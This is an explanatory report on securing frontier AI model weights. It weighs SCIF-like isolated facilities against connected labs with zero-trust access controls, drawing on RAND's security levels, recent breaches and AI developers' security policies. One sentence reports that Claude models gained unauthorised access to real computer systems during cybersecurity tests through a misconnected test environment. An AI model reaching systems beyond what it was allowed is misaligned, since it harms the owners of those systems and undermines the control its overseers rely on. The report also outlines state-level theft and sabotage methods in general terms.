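# Whether protecting the most valuable AI model weights requires physically isolated, SCIF-like facilities

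## What is being protected, from whom, and what a SCIF is

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Producing them takes a developer months of costly computing, and anyone who gets a copy can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Security researchers, AI companies and US officials disagree about how to keep the most valuable weights away from foreign intelligence services. One camp wants to keep them on computers with no link to the outside world, in buildings modelled on the Sensitive Compartmented Information Facility (SCIF). A SCIF is a room or building that the US government accredits for handling its most closely held intelligence. Critics think strict access controls, limits on outgoing data and secure chips would provide enough protection for much less money. Others would isolate only the most sensitive weights and research.

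### What a thief would take

During training, software adjusts billions or trillions of numbers, a little at a time, until the model's output improves. Those numbers, saved to disk, are the weights. A model with one trillion weights, at two bytes each, fills two terabytes. The US research organisation RAND, whose 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* supplies much of this field's vocabulary, put frontier models in the terabyte range and expected them to grow. RAND counted the size as an advantage for the defender, since a large transfer is easier to notice or block. That advantage disappears if nobody limits the transfer. Two terabytes fit on one portable drive, and an ordinary one-gigabit connection moves them in about four and a half hours. *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*, a 2025 guest commentary in AI Frontiers, called the copying trivial for someone with unthrottled access.

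RAND singled out weights, rather than training data or code, because a single file of weights contains the result of everything expensive about making a model. A thief avoids the cost of training, which RAND put in 2024 at $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To use the stolen file, the thief still needs hardware to run it, which RAND priced at under half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words), and knowledge of the model's architecture, which the thief may be able to infer from the weights. Research ideas are a different sort of target because a short conversation is enough to get them out of any building, and *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) gave them a separate set of security levels.

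A company can change a leaked password or close the account of a customer who misuses its online service, but it cannot take back model weights that have been copied to someone else's machines. Because the original file stays in place, the owner may not notice the theft. The thief can make exact copies, retrain the model until it stops refusing dangerous requests, and pass it on. The stolen model loses value as newer models overtake it, but this offers little protection if it was already dangerous when it was stolen.

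### What is known about weight theft

There is little public record of model weights being leaked or stolen. RAND counted one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about a Meta language model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. In both cases, people who had legitimately received a copy seem to have leaked it, with no break-in. The International AI Safety Report, a review of AI risks written for governments, found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025.

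That changed somewhat in November 2026, when Fireworks AI, a company that runs and trains models for more than 10,000 customers, disclosed further details of two intrusions from the month before. In the first, a criminal group stole internal credentials. In the second, attackers broke into an outside cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines and used it to reach the company's development systems. 杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, listed unfinished model weights belonging to a few customers among the data the intruders accessed, and Seyfferth (2026), in *Fireworks AI meldet den zweiten Hackerangriff binnen Wochen*, also named weights. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, mentioned only datasets and other AI-related data. None of the three mentioned a finished frontier model. These criminals wanted login tokens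 so they could resell access to AI services, and they reached the weights in the process.

Two other incidents in 2026 could be mistaken for weight theft. In April, a handful of people in a private online chat got access to Mythos, a model that Anthropic had described as too dangerous to release, according to Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group used earlier leaks to guess where the model was. Fortune reported that they used the model, but not that they copied it. In September, three US security agencies warned that six China-based firms had used distillation to extract capabilities from American models on a large scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Distillation means training a new model on an existing model's answers. It produces an imitation without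 access to the weight files, so a guarded building does nothing to prevent it as long as the public can query the model.

No developer has publicly confirmed that a state stole its best weights. That offers little reassurance, because the public record would look roughly the same if such thefts had happened. RAND noted that most intrusions by advanced groups last for years before anyone discovers them, and many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of top-end state attacks they knew of had never become public.

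### Five classes of attacker, five levels of defence

RAND sorted attackers into five operational capacity classes, OC1 to OC5, based on the resources available to an operation. Each class includes the abilities of those below it.

| Class | People and time | Budget for the operation | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited skills, several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists; untargeted mass attacks |
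| OC2 | One capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months; also insiders | Up to $1 million | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100 people with mixed expertise, one year | Up to $10 million | Many intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, several years | Up to $1 billion | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states |

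OC4 covers the everyday operations of a good intelligence service. Each involves a hundred people, including hackers, recruiters of human sources and specialists in physical entry, who have legal cover at home and can intercept communications. RAND estimated that the top cyber-capable nations can run such operations more than 100 times a year, and this frequency matters as much as the skill. If each operation had a 5 percent chance of success against a company's defences, the chance that at least one of 20 independent attempts would succeed is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. (Real attempts are not independent, since different attackers can find and exploit the same unnoticed flaw.) A prominent AI company should probably expect to face OC4 operations routinely.

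OC5 differs in kind as well as in budget. In the AI Frontiers commentator's sketch of what such an operation might look like, hackers probe the network, spymasters recruit agents at every rank of the company, a logistics team tampers with hardware before delivery, and other specialists study the building's power use and radio emissions, with a physical raid as the last resort. The billion-dollar figure understates the threat because it covers only the operation. States at this level already own implants, interception systems and a stock of zero-days (software flaws unknown to the maker), and RAND pointed out that using them once more costs little.

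RAND matched each attacker class with a security level of the same number, SL1 to SL5. It assigned measures to levels by listing 38 ways of getting at weights and having experts help score how feasible each was for each class, from 1 to 5. A countermeasure generally first appears at the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 for the method it counters. Eight of the 38 methods scored 1 for OC1 to OC3 and higher for OC4 or OC5, which partly explains why the top two levels look so unlike normal corporate security. RAND also makes a weaker claim for SL5 than for SL4. An SL4 system "can likely thwart" most OC4 operations, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most OC5 operations. In 2024 RAND judged SL5 out of reach and thought achieving it would probably require help from the national security community.

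RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but SL4 and SL5 rest on contested judgement. Some experts considered SL3 measures enough against every attacker, while others believed that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. If either view is right, there is no case for a SCIF-like building, because it would be unnecessary under the first and futile under the second.

A given set of weights might not attract OC5 at all, since each capable state mounts only a handful of such operations. Sella Nevo, the lead author of the RAND report, had AI Frontiers correct its article to say that a national AI project would need SL5 only if it were so strategic that keeping out top-priority state operations was critical. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft from a non-profit task force that includes security staff of the leading AI companies, was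 written mainly for the case of a company close to fully automating AI research.

### Inside a SCIF

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence publishes the construction rules for SCIFs in Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705) and its supporting technical standards. Some SCIFs match the popular image of a bunker with thick concrete walls and armed guards, while others are windowless suites in ordinary office blocks.

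They all have an unbroken perimeter. The walls run past the suspended ceiling to the structural slab above, and past any raised floor to the slab below, so that nobody can crawl over or under them. Ducts and pipes that pass through the shell need protection too. Sound insulation keeps people outside from understanding speech inside. Thiergart and colleagues call for a small vestibule at the entrances with interlocking doors, where one door stays shut until the other has closed, so that a stranger can't slip in behind an employee. Sensors monitor the space when it is empty, and a response force must arrive within a set number of minutes after an alarm. People must leave phones, smartwatches, cameras and USB drives outside.

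Electronic equipment gives off faint radio waves and sounds and causes fluctuations in its power supply. These can vary with the data being processed, so someone nearby can sometimes recover information from them. TEMPEST is the name for both the study of these leaks and the protection against them. In a building, that protection is mostly radio shielding and filters on the power lines. How much of this protection a SCIF needs depends on the site.

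Everyone who works unescorted in a SCIF holds a security clearance. Getting one can take months or years while investigators check the applicant's criminal and financial records and interview friends and relatives. Some applicants also take a polygraph test.

A private company with no classified material cannot build a SCIF, because the government grants the accreditation, but it can build a SCIF-like facility to much of the same standard. In the version Thiergart and colleagues set out for AI companies, the most capable models and their associated secrets take the place of classified information, the chief security officer or a site security manager acts as the accrediting authority, and a company vetting tier replaces the clearance. Companies can readily copy the physical construction, but they may not be able to copy the vetting. Thiergart and colleagues left open whether a company can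 screen people well enough without the government's involvement.

### Four measures under one name

In arguments about AI security, "isolation" usually refers to a combination of four measures: a guarded building, a disconnected network, shielding against emissions, and cleared staff. Each addresses a different attack. Guards and walls keep intruders away from the machines but don't stop a hacker who arrives over the internet. Disconnecting the network stops that hacker, but an employee can still walk out with a drive. Shielding only stops someone nearby from picking up the machines' emissions. Clearances make it less likely that a person with legitimate access works for a foreign service, but don't help against attacks that need no insider.

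In practice, the four measures are also used separately. Commercial data centres have guards but are connected to the internet, and a company can put shielded racks in an unshielded hall. RAND put the measures at different levels of its scale, with guarded data centres at SL2, a programme against insider threats at SL3, protection from the simplest TEMPEST attacks at SL4 and a completely isolated network only at SL5. None of the four keeps out a chip that an attacker altered before delivery, although an isolated network leaves few ways for such a chip to send data to the attacker.

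An isolated network has no connection to the internet or to the organisation's ordinary systems, but it may join several secured sites by encrypted links, much as US intelligence agencies link their SCIFs. Strictly speaking, an air-gapped system has no network path to the outside, so data crosses only on physical media. Thiergart and colleagues use "air-gapped" more loosely, for a network that can span several cities. A state can attack a long encrypted cable, and they were unsure whether anyone can secure such links well enough against OC5.

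If one or two of the four measures provide most of the protection, a company could adopt those and skip the rest of the SCIF. This makes alternatives to a SCIF appealing, and two come up often. One is zero trust, a design in which the system checks the identity, device and permission behind every request, even when the request comes from inside the company network. The US cybersecurity agency CISA grades organisations on how fully they have adopted zero trust. RAND requires a higher grade at each level from SL1 to SL4, so it treats zero trust as a foundation for the upper levels rather than an alternative to them.

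Confidential computing is hardware that keeps data encrypted except inside a protected part of the chip, so that even the machine's operator cannot read it. If weights were protected this way, a hacker who took over the server would see only encrypted data. RAND's experts overwhelmingly favoured it as a next step, though in mid-2024 they did not consider it ready for production. In March 2026, Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps in commercial AI chips. One is that the manufacturers' threat models exclude physical attacks, so the room holding the chips still has to be guarded.

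## The case for full isolation

People who want to keep the most valuable weights off every outside network usually start from RAND's security levels, but RAND itself recommends less isolation than they do. It makes an isolated network optional at SL3 and calls for separate machines with a few controlled links at SL4. It calls for nearly full isolation only at SL5, with an exception for models in everyday use.

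### What RAND asks for at each level

At SL3, RAND mainly wants to prevent anyone, including authorised staff, from opening the weights file and copying it. It accepts three ways of doing this. Staff can work through approved software that performs only a few operations, such as taking in text and returning the model's answer. They can also run any code they like on a machine that limits how much data comes out, or use an isolated network in a room that no storage device may enter or leave.

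The isolated network gives researchers the most freedom. They can run any code and look at unlimited output, because all they can carry away is what they remember or write on paper. RAND would let up to 50 people work this way. It found the arrangement promising for the most flexible research, but warned that it costs more than the alternatives and is hard to scale. Popular tools for debugging and interpretability research (the study of what happens inside a model) give users full access to the weights, so a developer at SL3 would have to rewrite those tools or move them to isolated machines.

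At SL4, the developer may keep the weights only on machines that are physically separate from everything around them. The isolated system can be a single server or a whole data centre. It still has links to the outside world, but the developer has to define each link, cap the total output in hardware, and pass all traffic through special-purpose chips that handle only simple requests. Nobody may bring a phone or laptop near it. The machines need at least a separate room, which rules out ordinary cloud hosting. RAND also recommends running test software inside the system that constantly tries to copy itself to the internet, so that the security team finds any gap before an attacker does.

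RAND says that SL4 does not require SCIF-like protection, only a setup that resists eavesdropping and the simplest TEMPEST attacks. RAND therefore judges that a company can probably hold off most everyday operations by foreign intelligence services without a SCIF or a fully disconnected network.

RAND's first option for storing weights at SL5 is a completely isolated network. Several people must approve anything that leaves it, including paper, and the total may not exceed 50 gigabytes a month. Staff carry the data out on encrypted, easily destroyed media that hold no more than a hundredth of the weights. They work on site and never alone. Armed guards protect the area, and about once a week inspectors check the machines for drill holes, swapped cables and hidden devices. Technicians physically remove or disable cameras, speakers and Wi-Fi parts instead of switching them off in software.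 If something breaks, nobody may plug in an outside device to fix it, even if customers lose service. However, RAND allows a few outside connections that production cannot do without, so the rules fall slightly short of complete isolation.

The second option is a hardware security module (HSM) that holds an entire model, a device that did not exist in 2024. An ordinary HSM is a sealed unit that stores a cryptographic key and uses it on request without revealing it. RAND proposed a version that could run and fine-tune a model but would have no function for outputting the weights. It would sit inside an SL4 setup, so it could keep a managed link to the outside. RAND thought this would be far more robust than anything else in its report, including the isolated network, because people could reach the weights only through a few fixed operations and there would be fewer settings to get wrong. It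 would not stop someone from abusing the permitted operations, and RAND listed many open design questions, such as how chips in different modules would share weights during training.

RAND needed the second option because people must be able to use the model. It expected training and some research to take place on the isolated network. Every deployment, including the company's own internal use, would run on the sealed modules. Engineers would load new models into the modules inside the isolated network, and no other device holding the weights could leave it.

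This exception covers only the network. Every SL5 system that contains the weights or can reach them still needs physical protection equal to what the US government requires for Top Secret/Sensitive Compartmented Information (TS/SCI), the material kept in SCIFs. RAND cites the ICD 705 specifications for some of these requirements and advises developers to ask the government for the rest, though it does not think the site needs government accreditation. Taken literally, the rule applies to every data centre that serves the model to the public.

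### Why RAND wants the weights offline

RAND did not believe that off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice could protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. Its first reason is that a connected system runs a great deal of code that outsiders can send data to, and some of that code has flaws nobody has reported yet. OpenSSL, a widely used program for encrypting internet traffic, had 21 high-severity flaws reported in nine years. Skilled attackers often find such flaws years before anyone reports them, so RAND expected capable states to have several unreported ones available at any time, which means a company can be open to attack even if it installs every update on the day it comes out.

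Defenders can add more barriers. RAND asks for four independent layers of defence at SL4 and eight at SL5, each of which should hold even if all the others fail. Disconnecting the network, by contrast, removes most of the code a remote attacker could reach.

AI models pose an additional security problem because the public has to be able to query them. RAND's Sella Nevo told AI Frontiers that there is currently no reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet and be sure that nobody can extract its weights. He contrasted this with cryptography, where decades of trial and error have shown that a system can use a key 100 million times without revealing it.

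The security that AI companies had in the mid-2020s makes the case for isolation look stronger. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), a report from the firm Gladstone AI, describes two flaws that a former OpenAI researcher said the company had left open for months. One gave users access to the weights of its most valuable model, and the other would have let any employee copy weights off the servers without anyone noticing. Insiders at leading labs also told Harris and Harris that states were regularly stealing model weights. These sources are anonymous, and no company has confirmed the thefts. If the researcher described the flaws correctly, at least one lab was far below SL5. But the flaws were failures of ordinary access control, which a better-run connected network might have avoided.

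The phrase "off-the-shelf" limits RAND's claim to the products and practices available in 2024. RAND did not say that every connected system must fail. Its sealed module would have a connection, and RAND would still trust it at SL5 if somebody built it.

### How far RAND's experts agreed

RAND's list of measures is a compromise between people who disagreed. RAND interviewed 32 people according to its report's methodology chapter, or 31 according to the conclusion. The 32 included 14 senior staff at leading AI companies and six government national security personnel.

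Apart from whether SL3 is already enough, the biggest disagreement was over measures likely to hurt productivity, collaboration and company culture. Isolation is an obvious example. Some people insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary, unfeasible or unjustified. Some also considered caps on outgoing data extremely useful, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to normal work.

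RAND found more agreement about which measures belong at each security level than about which ones provide most of the protection. This makes SL5 weaker evidence that experts support isolation in particular, because an expert could accept the whole SL5 list and still believe that the isolated network adds little to the other measures.

The list was also partly a research agenda, since RAND judged that SL5 could not be achieved in 2024. The SL5 Task Force, the group behind the draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues, set out to make it achievable. In a May 2025 talk, *Security* (2025), one of its leaders said the goal was to make SL5 available to US labs within three years, or by about May 2028. The group then had about 40 members. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, it now works with more than 50 participants, including data centre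 operators and chip providers. Nevo has also proposed a national sprint towards SL5 in an essay for the think tank IFP.

### Proposals that go further than RAND

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the most influential call for full isolation in June 2024. He wanted air-gapped data centres with physical security matching that of the most secure military bases. He would isolate the machines that run finished models as well as those that train them, because the machines that run models hold the same weights and will probably be more numerous. He went further than RAND by calling for all research staff to work from SCIFs, under security clearances and constant monitoring, because he wanted to protect research ideas as well as weights. A later RAND report agrees that ideas are much harder to contain, since they are spread across code, documents and people's heads.

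Aschenbrenner most feared the theft of a model that could do AI research by itself. A country that was years behind could run many copies of it to develop better models and catch up. He thought a lead of one or two years would give the United States time to make very powerful AI safe, while a lead of one or two months would force it to race. On this view, a developer should accept even a large loss of speed to prevent the theft. Aschenbrenner's example was a 10 percent slowdown. A single company that accepted it might lose to its competitors, but if every American lab did, the country would keep its full lead while slowing only slightly. He also wanted work to begin well before the models became dangerous, because new hardware and data centre designs take years.

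His forecasts are hard to judge. He thought artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, was a real possibility by about 2027, and that date has not passed. He also predicted that the key research breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months, so by June 2026 at the latest, but nobody outside the intelligence services can check this. He expected the US government to impose a security crackdown eventually, perhaps only when superintelligence was very close. As of December 2026, the leading American developers are still private companies.

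Harris and Harris spent a year studying how the United States could build and protect a national project to develop superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every task. They interviewed more than 100 specialists, including former special forces operators, intelligence professionals, lab researchers and data centre builders, and concluded that such a project would almost certainly need SL5. They propose building new data centres on undeveloped land far from cities and moving the research, including work on algorithms, to secured sites.

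Proponents of full isolation wanted new buildings because they doubted that existing ones could be upgraded. Protection against TEMPEST attacks requires space between the servers and the walls, which changes the layout of the whole site. Several teams were studying whether an existing data centre could reach the necessary standard, and their preliminary conclusion was that it could not. One security expert estimated that reaching SL4 alone would take 18 months to two years and a massive investment.

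Harris and Harris also argued that physical isolation would not be enough. A former special forces operator described an attack costing $20,000 to $30,000 that could put a $2 billion data centre out of action for at least six months. An adversary that can't steal the weights from an isolated site could sabotage it, wait for the developer to move the work somewhere less secure, and steal them there. This only works if the developer is in a race and can't stop. Harris and Harris therefore wanted protection against sabotage and a counterintelligence team that would disrupt foreign operations.

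Their evidence is hard to assess because most of the sources are anonymous and many key passages are blacked out. For example, they thought it plausible that some states can steal weights directly through electromagnetic or similar leaks, but the one demonstration they describe recovered only the architecture of a small model, from the power use of the machine running it. RAND's experts disagreed widely about such attacks. The case for a shielded building depends heavily on who is right, and the best evidence is probably classified.

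Forecasts about AI itself from early 2025 have held up fairly well. In February 2025, lab insiders said that AI was writing as much as half of their lab's code and would reach 75 percent by the end of that year. Many people in Silicon Valley expected AI to automate most software engineering within a year. As of December 2026, AI writes most of the code at the leading labs and often finishes software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. That is close to what the insiders expected, though people still direct and check much of the work. The expert estimated that a company that began building towards SL4 in April 2025 would finish between October 2026 and April 2027.

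The guest commentary in AI Frontiers described what a "Manhattan Project for AI" would involve if the government chose to start one. It proposed fortified data centres modelled on SCIFs, with their own servers and no outside connection. The project would also have to check its hardware for back doors, which most SCIFs do not need to do. The commentary included doubts about parts of the plan. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, said that top engineers would join a startup if told to live in rural North Dakota. Nevo said that SL5 would put only small groups under the strictest rules, because most work at a lab does not require direct access to the full weights.

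### The argument in steps

The case for full isolation depends on all six of the following claims. Different people dispute each claim, and many of them accept the other five.

1. Some weights will be valuable enough for a capable state to make stealing them a top priority. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) likewise counts capable states and insiders among the threats to frontier data centres. People who expect China to catch up without stealing anything reject this claim.
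2. The harm from a theft would justify years of expense and slower research. People who put speed first disagree, since a country can also lose its lead by slowing itself down. Harris and Harris share this worry, and want the government to help pay for tools that make secure work less tedious.
3. No system with a link to the outside can withstand such a state. Supporters of connected labs reject this, and so do those who expect secure chips or hard limits on outgoing data to do the job.
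4. Once the link is gone, guards, shielding, vetting and inspections can deal with the attacks that remain. The RAND interviewees who thought nothing could seriously hinder an OC5 operation reject this.
5. Isolation has to cover the whole research effort and every machine that runs the model. Nevo and others who would isolate only the most sensitive work reject this.
6. A developer can still hire good people, train models and serve customers under these conditions. Ball doubts the hiring, and RAND thought that serving customers at SL5 would take further research and development.

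Nobody can yet buy a connected system that would withstand a top-priority state operation, which is enough to justify isolating a model that needs SL5 protection now. People already know how to disconnect a network and guard a building, whereas RAND's sealed module still needed years of development in 2024. Until that hardware arrived, the developer would have to keep the model largely in-house and give up much of the revenue that pays for training the next one. The stronger claim, that no connected system can withstand such an operation, most needs support because RAND said something narrower.

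## The case for connected labs with strong access controls

People who would keep AI labs connected base their case on how thefts usually happen. Attackers seldom need to break through a company's strongest defences, because they can steal a password, find a misconfigured server, or copy the file from a forgotten machine. On this view, a lab that fixes those weaknesses gets most of the protection it needs and can keep its cloud computers, its customers and its usual way of working.

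### Checking every request

On a traditional company network, staff pass one strong barrier, such as a firewall or a remote login, and many internal systems then give them access because of where they are connecting from. An attacker who takes over one employee's laptop gets the same access and can move from machine to machine until they find something valuable. A stronger outer barrier can make this worse if the people behind it become less careful.

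Under zero trust, being inside the lab's network doesn't by itself give anyone access. Suppose an attacker steals a researcher's password and tries to open the weights. The system also requires a physical security key, which the attacker doesn't have. If the attacker controls the researcher's own laptop with the key plugged in, the system may still block access because the laptop is running unapproved software. If the laptop passes that check, a colleague still has to approve the request, because a well-run lab gives the researcher no standing permission to read the weights.

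RAND's catalogue of real attacks includes many that strong access controls address. An intruder got into Uber in 2022 by tricking staff, and got past its login-confirmation app the same way. Lapsus$, a loose group that included teenagers, used similar tricks to reach sensitive information at Microsoft, Nvidia and Samsung. The breach of the password manager LastPass began on an employee's personal computer, through a software flaw for which the maker had released a fix more than two years earlier.

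An isolated facility doesn't protect copies of the weights kept elsewhere, which someone would still have to find and delete. RAND warned that a thief can take the weights from a less secure copy however well the company protects the main one, and it recommends that developers gather all copies onto a few monitored systems as early as SL2. Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads the SL5 Task Force, said in her May 2025 talk *Security* that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own hardware and laptops.

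Known incidents at AI companies fit the same pattern. The first Fireworks intruders used stolen credentials, and the flaws a former OpenAI researcher described were failures of access control. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary of the company's document, reports that in April 2026 contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to get a key to Anthropic's models. This appears to be the Mythos episode Fortune covered. The key worked for about two weeks. Anthropic cut off access within 90 minutes of finding out, and the contractors did not reach the weights.

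Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests because an outside evaluator's test environment was mistakenly connected to the internet. Anthropic admitted that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence.

This record over-represents attacks that victims notice. Teenagers who boast about a break-in get caught, but a state that exploits unknown flaws may never appear in the statistics. A lab can use these cases to decide what to fix first, but not to estimate how much risk would remain afterwards.

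### Google after Operation Aurora

Google is the best-known example of a company that chose this approach after a serious attack. In January 2010 it disclosed that attackers operating from China had broken into its systems and stolen intellectual property. The campaign, known as Operation Aurora, also hit other large American companies. RAND attributes it to targeted phishing, in which attackers tailor a message to the person they want to trick. The attackers also used a flaw in Internet Explorer that Microsoft had not yet fixed.

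Google responded in 2011 by starting a project called BeyondCorp, which did away with the trusted internal network. It put its internal applications behind a gateway that staff could reach from the public internet. For each request, the gateway checks who the user is, whether the device is in the company's inventory, and whether its software is up to date enough for that application. An employee at a desk in a Google office faces the same checks as one in a café.

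Supporters of connected labs find BeyondCorp encouraging because Google had just lost secrets to a capable foreign attacker and still judged that it could protect a large workforce online. Model weights should also be easier to protect this way than ordinary documents. Engineers have to read design documents to do their jobs, but RAND found that most work with a model does not require open access to the full weights.

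Outsiders can't tell how many later state attacks BeyondCorp stopped, or whether any succeeded unnoticed. BeyondCorp also does little to stop someone who passes every check. Thiergart wrote in *Security* that a Google engineer had left with more than 500 documents about chip design. And the gateway is software that faces the internet, so an attacker who knows of a flaw in it may be able to skip the checks.

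### Zero trust in RAND's levels

As RAND raises the CISA grade it requires for zero trust, it also tightens the rules for the machines that hold the weights.

| Level | CISA grade | What the grade means, roughly | Network around the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Traditional | Staff set permissions by hand, under fixed rules | Ordinary connected systems |
| SL2 | Initial | The organisation has begun to automate its checks | Connected servers, with all copies tracked |
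| SL3 | Advanced | Automated checks share information centrally | Restricted software access, capped output or an isolated network |
| SL4 | Optimal | Systems grant the least access needed, for as long as needed | Separate machines with a few controlled links |
| SL5 | Optimal, carried over from SL4 | As at SL4 | Complete isolation, except for production use |

RAND lists zero trust among the measures for the company's general network and for sensitive assets other than the weights, and it lists separate measures for the machines that store the weights. Zero trust makes it harder for an intruder to become a trusted user, and isolation leaves that user fewer ways to reach the weights or send them out. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that modern, well-run security foundations were important, partly because the other measures depend on them.

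SL4 already rules out normal cloud hosting and requires hardware limits on output, so someone who thinks SL4 is enough cannot cite RAND in support of an ordinary connected lab. A lab that ran its whole network like BeyondCorp but kept its weights in a commercial cloud would be closer to SL3, which RAND designed to stop crime syndicates and insiders.

Stopping at SL4 still has large advantages for a developer, which can serve customers over a controlled link and doesn't need SCIF-like protection. But the developer accepts that a top-priority state operation may succeed. It can justify that risk for its most valuable model only by arguing that no state is likely to rank the weights among its few top targets, or that the extra SL5 measures would do little against a state that did.

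### What Anthropic does and promises

*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes ASL-3, the standard Anthropic uses to protect models that might help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. ASL-3 added more than 100 security controls. An employee who needs access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. Company laptops run only approved software.

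The least conventional measure is to limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold weights. Anthropic wanted to set the limits so low that its security team would probably notice a theft before it was complete, even if the attacker already controlled much of the network. Setting them also forced the company to find out what data was leaving its systems and why. Anthropic called the first version preliminary and expected to lower the limits over time. It said it might eventually have to move the weights to air-gapped networks, and that the limits were a step in that direction.

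Anthropic tightened these controls in 2026. In early April its security team began a company-wide effort that took priority over other work, including research where necessary, and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Its computing clusters now block outgoing traffic unless someone has allowed it. Internal services must verify each other's identity, and fewer people and automated accounts have permanent access to systems containing weights. Anthropic explained that its exposure had been growing faster than its defences, and that Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers.

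Anthropic's ASL-3 protections are meant to stop hacktivists, criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, ordinary insiders and state-backed groups that use broad, untargeted methods. They exclude states that specifically target Anthropic, using new combinations of attacks or recruiting its staff, and about ten non-state groups with state-level resources. Anthropic's reason for the exclusion was that further testing should confirm that an ASL-3 model would add little to these attackers' ability to do harm.

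In May 2025, just as its security standard came into force, Anthropic narrowed it to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all insiders whom a state had compromised. Previously, the standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, a post on the forum LessWrong, disputed that the company met even its own standard. Among other things, the post questioned whether Anthropic could keep out employees of partner companies who can physically reach the machines.

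*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* quotes ten weight-security controls, including hourly fresh logins for powerful cloud accounts, but Anthropic blacked out caveats on six of them. The report also states that no frontier developer, including Anthropic, could yet stop sophisticated insiders or state attackers who chain together unknown flaws.

Anthropic recommends stronger security for the industry than it promises to adopt itself. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) says that any developer of a model that could automate the work of large, top-tier research teams should show that theft of the weights would not make catastrophic harm significantly more likely, even if a leading state backed the thief. Anthropic expects this to require roughly SL4. It will not commit to SL4 unilaterally, and promises instead to fund research into extreme security and to log all its critical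 AI development. GovAI, a research centre, gives the company's reasoning in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*: if Anthropic met such requirements while competitors didn't, it might fall behind, which it thinks would make the world less safe.

SL4 looks low for a model close to automating AI research. RAND designed SL4 to withstand routine state attacks, while Thiergart and colleagues drafted their SL5 standard mainly for models like this. A reader commenting on *The Checklist*, an essay about what succeeding at AI safety will involve, also argued that AI able to speed up research more than fivefold needs SL5 or better. Anthropic would set the requirement by the strongest plausible attacker outside a credible international or industry-wide safety regime, so SL4 might be enough if the most capable states joined one, but probably not if they stayed outside.

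### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI also combines connected systems with some isolation. In June 2024 it said that several people had to approve access to stored research weights, and that its research machines could reach only listed internet addresses. Wilkins's *Increasingly Paranoid OpenAI Has Installed Fingerprint Scanners and Airgapped Systems* summarises a Financial Times report from a year later, which said OpenAI had tightened security by installing fingerprint scanners, better protecting its data centres, and requiring approval for its computers to make outside connections. OpenAI also limited which employees could know about a sensitive project and where they could discuss it, a practice it called "information tenting", according to the report.

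A system that blocks connections by default and allows approved ones is not strictly air-gapped, despite the headline. OpenAI said Chinese rivals had targeted it, but Wilkins reported no commitment from the company to stop a particular class of attacker.

Google DeepMind uses RAND's scale in its Frontier Safety Framework. The 2025 versions recommended levels from about SL2, for models that could give serious help with weapons or cyberattacks, to about SL4, for models that could automate AI research. The highest target was below SL5 and about the same as Anthropic's.

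### Objections to SCIF-like measures

Among security professionals, the interviewees who told RAND that SL3 was enough against every attacker reject SCIF-like measures most bluntly. RAND did not name them or explain their reasoning, so their view carries limited weight.

Thiergart's objections are more useful because she wants SL5 but still thinks much of the government's model would fail at an AI company. In *Security*, she said that US clearances take too long for the industry and that many technical staff, including some who would be hard to replace, are not US citizens. Dividing information as strictly as secret government programmes do would slow the work too much, and few leading engineers would move to a data centre in the desert. She wanted labs to adapt government methods where possible and otherwise invent new ones. Her argument is against copying how a SCIF handles people, and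 she accepted that SL5 might involve air-gapping.

In May 2026, Anthropic wrote that initial discussions had left it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, when powerful AI might arrive. Its *Previous goals* describes a planned study that would simulate, on a very small scale, isolated networks with a few limited remote connections. Anthropic postponed the study and assigned the staff to general security improvements, which it expected to do more good in the meantime.

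Five months later, Anthropic had become more positive about isolation. On October 19 it reported that it had prototyped its main research work under extreme security and was testing how much the restrictions slowed people down. It had set aside equally strict physical security in favour of other work. Anthropic, which has given perhaps the most detailed public account of connected security, also planned to move some of the systems that run its models into isolated environments in the near future.

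### A state with many unknown flaws

Zero trust's weakest point is its reliance on software to check access. An attacker who knows of an unreported flaw in the login system, the gateway or the underlying operating system may not need a password or a colleague's approval.

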